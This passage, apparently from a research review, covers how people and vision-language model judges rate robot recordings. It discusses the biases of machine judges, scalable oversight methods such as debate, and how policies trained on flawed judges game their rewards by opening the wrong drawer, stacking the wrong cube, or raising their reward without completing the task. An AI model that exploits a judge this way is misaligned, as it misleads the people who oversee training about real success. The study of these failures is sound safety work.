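Asking raters to explain their choices is a simpler way to make them pay attention. Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 comparisons for *RobotArena ∞* and report that requiring a written justification led to more accurate annotations. They give no figures for the improvement, describe no comparison group, and don't explain how they measured accuracy.

It is also unclear whether the raters wrote before or after choosing. The main text says that they explained their choice, while the appendix says that they described each robot's attempt before choosing. The order matters because raters who must describe both attempts first have to watch both, while raters who write afterward can make up a reason for their choice.

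A fair test would randomly assign some raters to explain their choices in writing and others only to choose, using pairs for which a sensor or the simulator had recorded which attempt was better. Until someone runs such a test, the better reason to collect explanations is that they show which criteria people used, as they did in RoboArena.

### Rater time per reliable verdict

The table shows the estimated time people would need per recording to reach a reliability of 0.90 across a large set. The estimates use the ICCs from Maniar's trial and the comparison counts from Verhavert's group, and assume that each recording lasts five minutes. They also include five minutes to fill in a form, since all 20 surgeons in the pterygium study by Zhang and colleagues said they could complete theirs within that time. They leave out the time needed to choose the winner of a comparison.

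| Design | Work per recording | Rater-minutes per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Global scale, trained surgeons | 4 ratings | 40, plus training |
| Global scale, untrained surgeons | 6 ratings | 60 |
| Checklist, untrained surgeons | 19 ratings | 190 |
| Pairs, one video after the other | 26 to 37 viewings | 130 to 185 |
| Pairs, both videos at once | 13 to 18.5 comparisons | 65 to 93 |

If training helps, it saves more time than it takes by the second recording. Training four surgeons for seven minutes each takes 28 minutes in total, and each recording then takes 20 minutes less to rate. The time needed for paired videos depends heavily on whether a rater can follow both at once, which is easier with two short robot clips than with two operations.

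Using a crowd can also shorten the wait for ratings by days. In the renal artery study, the experts' ratings took 13 days to arrive, while a crowd provided 548 ratings in 11.5 hours. The crowd's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.82, but in the study of esophagus operations, the two groups' scores for short clips barely agreed. An evaluator would therefore need to check that a crowd can judge the particular task before relying on it.

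Judging robot clips takes much less time. At the plain interface's 11.7 seconds per pair, 13 to 18.5 comparisons per recording would take about 2.5 to 3.6 minutes. Ranking policies takes even less, because it doesn't require a reliable verdict on every recording. In RoboArena, about 100 comparisons were enough to rank seven policies well, and judging that many recorded pairs at the same speed would take about 20 minutes.

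For the same purpose, FARPLS may save little or no time. If mistakes are random and two policies are nearly equal, the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart is proportional to 1 / (2c − 1), where c is the share of repeated pairs that get the same answer. With c at 0.89 instead of 0.79, an evaluator needs 26% fewer comparisons, but each takes 39% longer, so the total time rises by about 3%. FARPLS would still be worthwhile if recordings were scarce, or if it revealed faults that most raters would otherwise miss, since more comparisons would not correct those errors.

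## Machine judges and AI help for human raters

People can rank seven policies in about 20 minutes, but training a single policy takes far more judgments. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, each training run used 5,040 attempts, which would take a person 14 hours to judge at ten seconds each.

Robotics developers therefore often use a vision-language model as the judge. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes four uses for the model's verdicts: rewarding a policy during training, filtering training data, ranking policies, and deciding whether a robot should try again. Developers typically treat the verdicts as always right.

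Machine judges can save a lot of time and money. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes one that takes 0.26 seconds per attempt and costs about $0.19 per thousand verdicts in computing time, not counting video processing. It could judge all 5,040 attempts in 22 minutes for about a dollar.

### How a machine judge reaches a verdict

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) gives the exact instructions for its judge, GPT-5. The model receives 32 evenly spaced frames from a video, in order, along with the robot's task. It is instructed to report success only if the robot fully completed the task. It returns a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

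RoboJev uses ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other cameras. It calculates a probability of success without writing an explanation, and the developer decides how high that probability must be to count as a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a plain yes or no was too optimistic, and accepted a success only if the model's probability of "yes" was above 0.8. This cutoff greatly reduced false successes, though it was tested on only 40 trajectories. A stricter cutoff can also reject more real successes.

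Sampling frames makes brief events easy to miss. Ten frames spread over 30 seconds are 3.3 seconds apart, so a half-second slip has about a 15% chance of appearing in one of them. With 32 frames, the chance is about 50%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines another problem, which is how paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same attempt.

### FailBench

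Most earlier tests of these judges used recordings from a single project, often with staged failures. FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the original researchers' success labels and tested 13 models.

The reported scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge labels correctly. A judge that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The table shows five of the 13 models.

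| Judge | Type | All sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Robot failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Robot failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The best judge was wrong about one attempt in four. On contact-rich assembly, where people operated a robot arm to put parts together on a test board, no model scored above 0.60.

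The five models built to detect robot failures all scored below the general models they were made from, two of them by less than half a point. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but failures made up 79.7% of its original test set, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. In one part of FailBench, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

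Navasardyan and colleagues also examined some of the judges' mistakes. The judges usually detected when a robot moved the wrong object, but they often missed a slipped grasp or a gripper that closed on nothing. They tended to classify attempts as successes when the evidence was unclear. In one example, a gripper failed to pick up some grapes. The grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma had all three views and classified the attempt as a success. Its wrong answers also came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain the errors.

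The evidence for this bias toward judging success is informal. The researchers followed no fixed protocol when they read the mistakes, and most of the reasoning they read came from Gemma. Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 12 of 30 staged household failures, which also suggests a bias toward success. But RoboFAC-7B and another specialized detector were strongly biased toward judging failure, so not all machine judges favor success.

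FailBench doesn't measure how well people judge the same images, so the 0.77 doesn't show that the models are worse than human raters. Two of the sources provide only the first and last frames of each attempt. Four others recorded force or sound, which the judges didn't receive.

Combining judges helped little. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, but would have scored about 0.83 if their errors had been independent, so the judges must often have failed on the same attempts.

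Zooming in helped slightly more. One model was given four frames and the task, and drew a box around the part of the picture that would decide the outcome. The judge saw only that part. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, a gain reported as 2.3 points in the paper's text and 2.4 in its abstract. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. It raised the score on contact-rich assembly only from 0.567 to 0.591, which suggests that small image size is not the main problem there.

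### Familiar robots, new laboratories and newer models

OSCAR's judge errs mostly by marking successes as failures, the opposite of the error Navasardyan and colleagues describe. Wu and Gao tested it on 100 real recordings, half of them successes, and it matched the human label on 78. It correctly labeled 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. The strict instruction to require full completion may be one reason.

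At those rates, a policy that succeeds in 50% of attempts would appear to succeed in 38%, and one that succeeds in 90% would appear to succeed in 60%. The better policy would still rank higher if the judge made errors at the same rate for both. However, Wu and Gao use the judge on videos generated by a world model, and they checked it only on real videos.

RoboJev did much better on a familiar type of robot than on unfamiliar ones. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 attempts from a collection that also supplied some of its training data, but 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that weren't in its robot training data. The general model it was built from scored 79.4% on the same 459 attempts, so the extra training didn't help it judge unfamiliar robots.

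RoboJev also correctly labeled 93.3% of 135 clips from public datasets. The original sample had 200 clips, but Chen left 65 out of the score because the person who labeled them found their outcomes ambiguous. If RoboJev had guessed on those 65, its accuracy on all 200 would have been about 79%.

Newer general models score well on the same tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the 268 attempts when given only four frames of each. The best of FailBench's 13 judges scored 78% on a different selection from the same collection. The two selections aren't equally hard, but a gap this large suggests progress. On 80 of the 268 attempts, from two tasks that RoboJev wasn't trained on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%, compared with 92.5% for RoboJev. None of these results covers FailBench's assembly task, where judges did worst.

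The judging procedure can matter more than the choice of model. On the 6,500 kitchen rollouts, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the human labels 86.12% of the time when it judged the final frames directly. Lyu and colleagues raised this to 96.88% with PROVE, a procedure in which the model writes down the conditions for success before it sees the outcome. The model bases these conditions on the instruction, pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and an AI-generated picture of the finished task. A much smaller model improved from 82.52% to 96.83% with the same procedure.

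Some of the gain came from the extra information, because the direct judges never saw the starting scene. Setting the conditions first also helped, since agreement fell to 90.42% when the smaller model could look at the generated picture again while checking the result. The remaining errors mostly involved switching on appliances and closing doors fully, where the evidence may be a gap of a few millimeters.

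### Judges scored against human labels

Most of these scores measure agreement with people, so a machine judge isn't penalized for making the same mistakes people make. For example, if the kitchen annotator mislabeled 2.4% of the rollouts, a perfect judge would match only 97.6% of the labels, while a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotator would score 100%.

Surgery has the same problem. In *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues (2021) had four surgeons rate the skill in 949 clips of a step in gallbladder removal, from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings from an instrument's movement. It distinguished good from poor skill, as the surgeons defined them, with 87% accuracy. Its predictions were within one point of the surgeons' rating 70% of the time, but if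 the ratings followed a bell curve, always predicting the average of 3.7 would do almost as well.

The most important input was the number of frames in which the instrument appeared, which is closely related to how long the step took. The program may therefore have learned mainly that surgeons give slow work low ratings. Lavanchy and colleagues did not test its scores against patients' outcomes.

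Machine judges can also learn errors from other machine judges. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 provided or checked the labels for about a fifth of RoboJev's training attempts. If those models make the same kind of error, RoboJev can learn it, and comparing RoboJev with them won't reveal it.

Better reference labels, such as those from a force sensor or from the person who stood beside RoboJev's familiar robot, reduce the problem. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot safety, compared its automatic evaluators with human labels on 240 rollouts and found close agreement. It treats the human labels as a visual check rather than the physical truth, because people may miss a brief contact on video.

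### Computer support for gymnastics judges

Gymnastics has used a machine judge at Olympic qualifying competitions. FIG and the technology company Fujitsu began working on it in 2017, and Fujitsu (2023) announced its introduction on all ten apparatuses at that year's world championships.

GovTech's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Gymnastics Judging* describes a system in which four to eight cameras around each apparatus record the gymnast, and software reconstructs the positions of the joints in three dimensions. The software then compares these positions with the rulebook's definition of each element, such as a leap that requires a 180-degree split. Using several cameras avoids the distorted angles that a judge sees from one seat.

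In early 2024, the system still only assisted human judges. A supervising jury could use it when a gymnast challenged a difficulty score or when a judge and a supervisor disagreed significantly. After one such review in 2023, an Australian's pommel horse score rose by more than three points because the judges had not counted all his elements. A Croatian gymnast gained 0.2 points, enough for a silver medal and a place at the Olympics.

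The system could recognize about 2,000 elements and matched human identification about 90% of the time. If mismatches were independent, it would match a person on all ten elements of a routine only about 35% of the time, which is a good reason to limit it to reviews. But the 90% also depends on the people it was compared with, since some of the mismatches may have been their mistakes.

People still judged artistry, and FIG did not consider the system ready for some dance elements and connections between skills. For *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, Allen, Fenton and Parry interviewed nine gymnasts, coaches, judges and others, most of whom believed that a computer couldn't judge artistry. They were more hopeful that it could judge consistently. One judge described working from six in the morning until ten at night two days in a row.

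Outsiders couldn't easily check the reviews. According to GovTech, FIG's score sheets didn't record when judges had used the system, and the Croatian gymnast didn't know whether it had decided his case.

### Scalable oversight, from text to video

AI can also help people judge without replacing them, which is one aim of scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei's group and describes several proposals from 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which case is stronger. Iterated amplification breaks a hard task into parts that people can supervise. Recursive reward modeling builds layers of AI evaluators that ultimately depend on human judgments.

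*The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that, in theory, debate lets a judge with limited computing power reach correct answers to problems believed to be far too hard for that judge alone, provided both sides argue perfectly. Real debaters and judges are not perfect, so the idea needs testing, and researchers have mostly tested it on text.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports debate as a way for weaker judges to assign rewards, and it describes some earlier experiments. In 2022, Saunders's group found that larger models' answers were harder to criticize, but the models were also better critics. In 2025, Engels's group tested oversight in four games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew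 stronger.

Human judges in a debate have their own weaknesses. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a judge should start without a preferred answer and shouldn't know which side the untrusted system favors. Oversight methods such as debate are also hard to compare. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that earlier experiments don't generalize from one method to another. They propose measuring how much each method favors an AI that tells the truth over one that deceives. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank the main methods for practical use.

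Few tests use video or robots, and there seem to be no trials in which people judged robot recordings with the help of an AI critic or a debate. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) is the closest visual test of debate. Two models that could see an image debated a question about it, and a third model, which saw only text, chose the winner. The debates produced better answers than either debater alone.

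That experiment used still images and no human judges, and the models debated only when their answers differed, so there would be no debate if both mistook a closed gripper for a successful grasp. The judge's ability also matters. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) found that weaker video models gave overly generous scores and couldn't reliably evaluate stronger models.

Studies of simpler help show both a benefit and a risk. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people divided videos into segments, sometimes starting from an AI's suggestions. The suggestions cut the time by a median of 35% for most participants and made their results more alike. The researchers think the results were more alike because the boundaries between segments were clearer, not because their meaning changed. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI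 for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), AI suggestions made people's scoring of medical recordings more accurate and more consistent, but the study measured accuracy against the same standard used to train the AI. The risk is that people can also agree more closely because they accept the same wrong suggestion.

For robot recordings, the most useful AI critic would make claims that a person can check. It might report that a cup moved at 12.4 seconds, before the gripper touched it. The rater could then replay that moment or look at the force readings, which is easier than searching the whole recording. FARPLS already lets raters jump to collisions and other key moments, but it doesn't provide arguments for a verdict.

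How people and machines divide the work affects how many failures they catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recordings contain a dangerous failure, and a person misses 30% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of safe runs, as the radiologists did in their normal work. Suppose also that an AI judge is right 77% of the time on both failures and safe runs, and that its errors are independent of the person's.

| Arrangement | Dangerous runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Recordings a person watches |
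|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 7.0 | 198 | 1,000 |
| Person watches only what the AI flags | 5.4 | 46 | 235 |
| Both judge everything, and either can flag | 9.3 | 380 | 1,000 |

Using the AI as a filter saves most of the person's time but lets more failures through. Using it as a second opinion catches more failures but raises many false alarms. If the AI missed the same failures as the person, the last arrangement would catch only 7.7 failures. The person might also do better when watching only flagged recordings, because failures would make up 3.3% of them instead of 1%.

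### How training multiplies a rater's mistake

A rating error that barely affects measurement can become serious in training. Suppose raters accept an attempt as successful when the robot opens the wrong drawer. If a policy does this in 1% of attempts, the raters overstate its success rate by one percentage point. But if developers train the policy on those ratings, opening the wrong drawer receives the same reward as opening the right one, and the policy may start doing it more often.

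Luo and colleagues give a formula for this. In a simplified version that uses the average score for each kind of outcome:

new share = old share × exp(k × score) / total

Here k is how strongly training optimizes for the reward, and the total makes the new shares add up to 100%. The table applies the formula to their drawer experiment with k set to 2, which roughly fits the results. The score for other failures follows from the published averages.

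| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Share from the formula | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

The average score across all attempts was 0.32. Under gentle training, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. The usual accuracy check, which compares a random success with a random failure, did not reveal the danger. The reward model scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

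The effect can be much larger. In a task where the robot had to stack a red cube, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. This happened in one of three cube arrangements, the one Luo and colleagues had predicted.

Their prediction method gives human raters a manageable job. Before training, a person labels between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained policy, and the developer checks whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. The check works only for failures that someone has thought to label and that a rater can recognize.

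In simulation, they could also correct the reward by putting every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, redrawing the final images and scoring those instead. An attempt that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. With this correction, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

The same reasoning applies when the reward model learns from people who share a mistake, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to hold an object. In the worst case, the policy learns nothing useful. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut, with only a vision-language model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising, but the robot never completed the task.

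A more accurate judge can still be a useful source of rewards. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with PROVE-Lite, a faster version of PROVE, and its success rate rose from 50.17% to 56.58%. Training on the simulator's own verdicts raised it only to 52.00%. However, PROVE measured these success rates, and PROVE-Lite was trained on PROVE's labels. If the policy learned behavior that both wrongly scored as success, its measured success rate would rise without real improvement. Having people review a sample of the trained policy's attempts would help rule this out.

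### When behavior outpaces the rater

Robots may come to move faster than people can follow, or in ways no person would. Gymnastics judges already face a similar problem. Five of the nine people Allen and colleagues interviewed, including both judges, said gymnasts' skills were becoming hard to see with the naked eye.

People don't need to match a performer's skill to judge the result. Someone who could never seat a peg in a tenth of a second can still use a gauge to check whether it is seated. In one study, judges who had performed vaults themselves scored them no more accurately than judges who hadn't. Replays and slow motion let raters see more. Some questions, such as whether a robot may pick up toast with its gripper fingers, depend on what people want, so sensor readings can't settle them.

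But comparisons become less informative about success as policies improve. If two policies each succeed in half their attempts, half of all pairs contain one success and one failure. If each succeeds 95% of the time, fewer than 10% of pairs do, and in 90% both attempts succeed. The rater must choose between those mainly on style. Training on those choices could reward quick movement just because raters like it, or discourage a safe technique because it looks strange. The text experiments suggest that AI help also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows.

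Human comparison is therefore a poor way to check physical facts about very fast or unfamiliar behavior, but people can still decide which facts matter. A restaurant owner could set a limit on how hard a robot may grip a glass, and a force sensor could check the grip at any speed. Such limits protect only against harms that someone has thought to specify, so people would still need to watch some recordings for unexpected problems.
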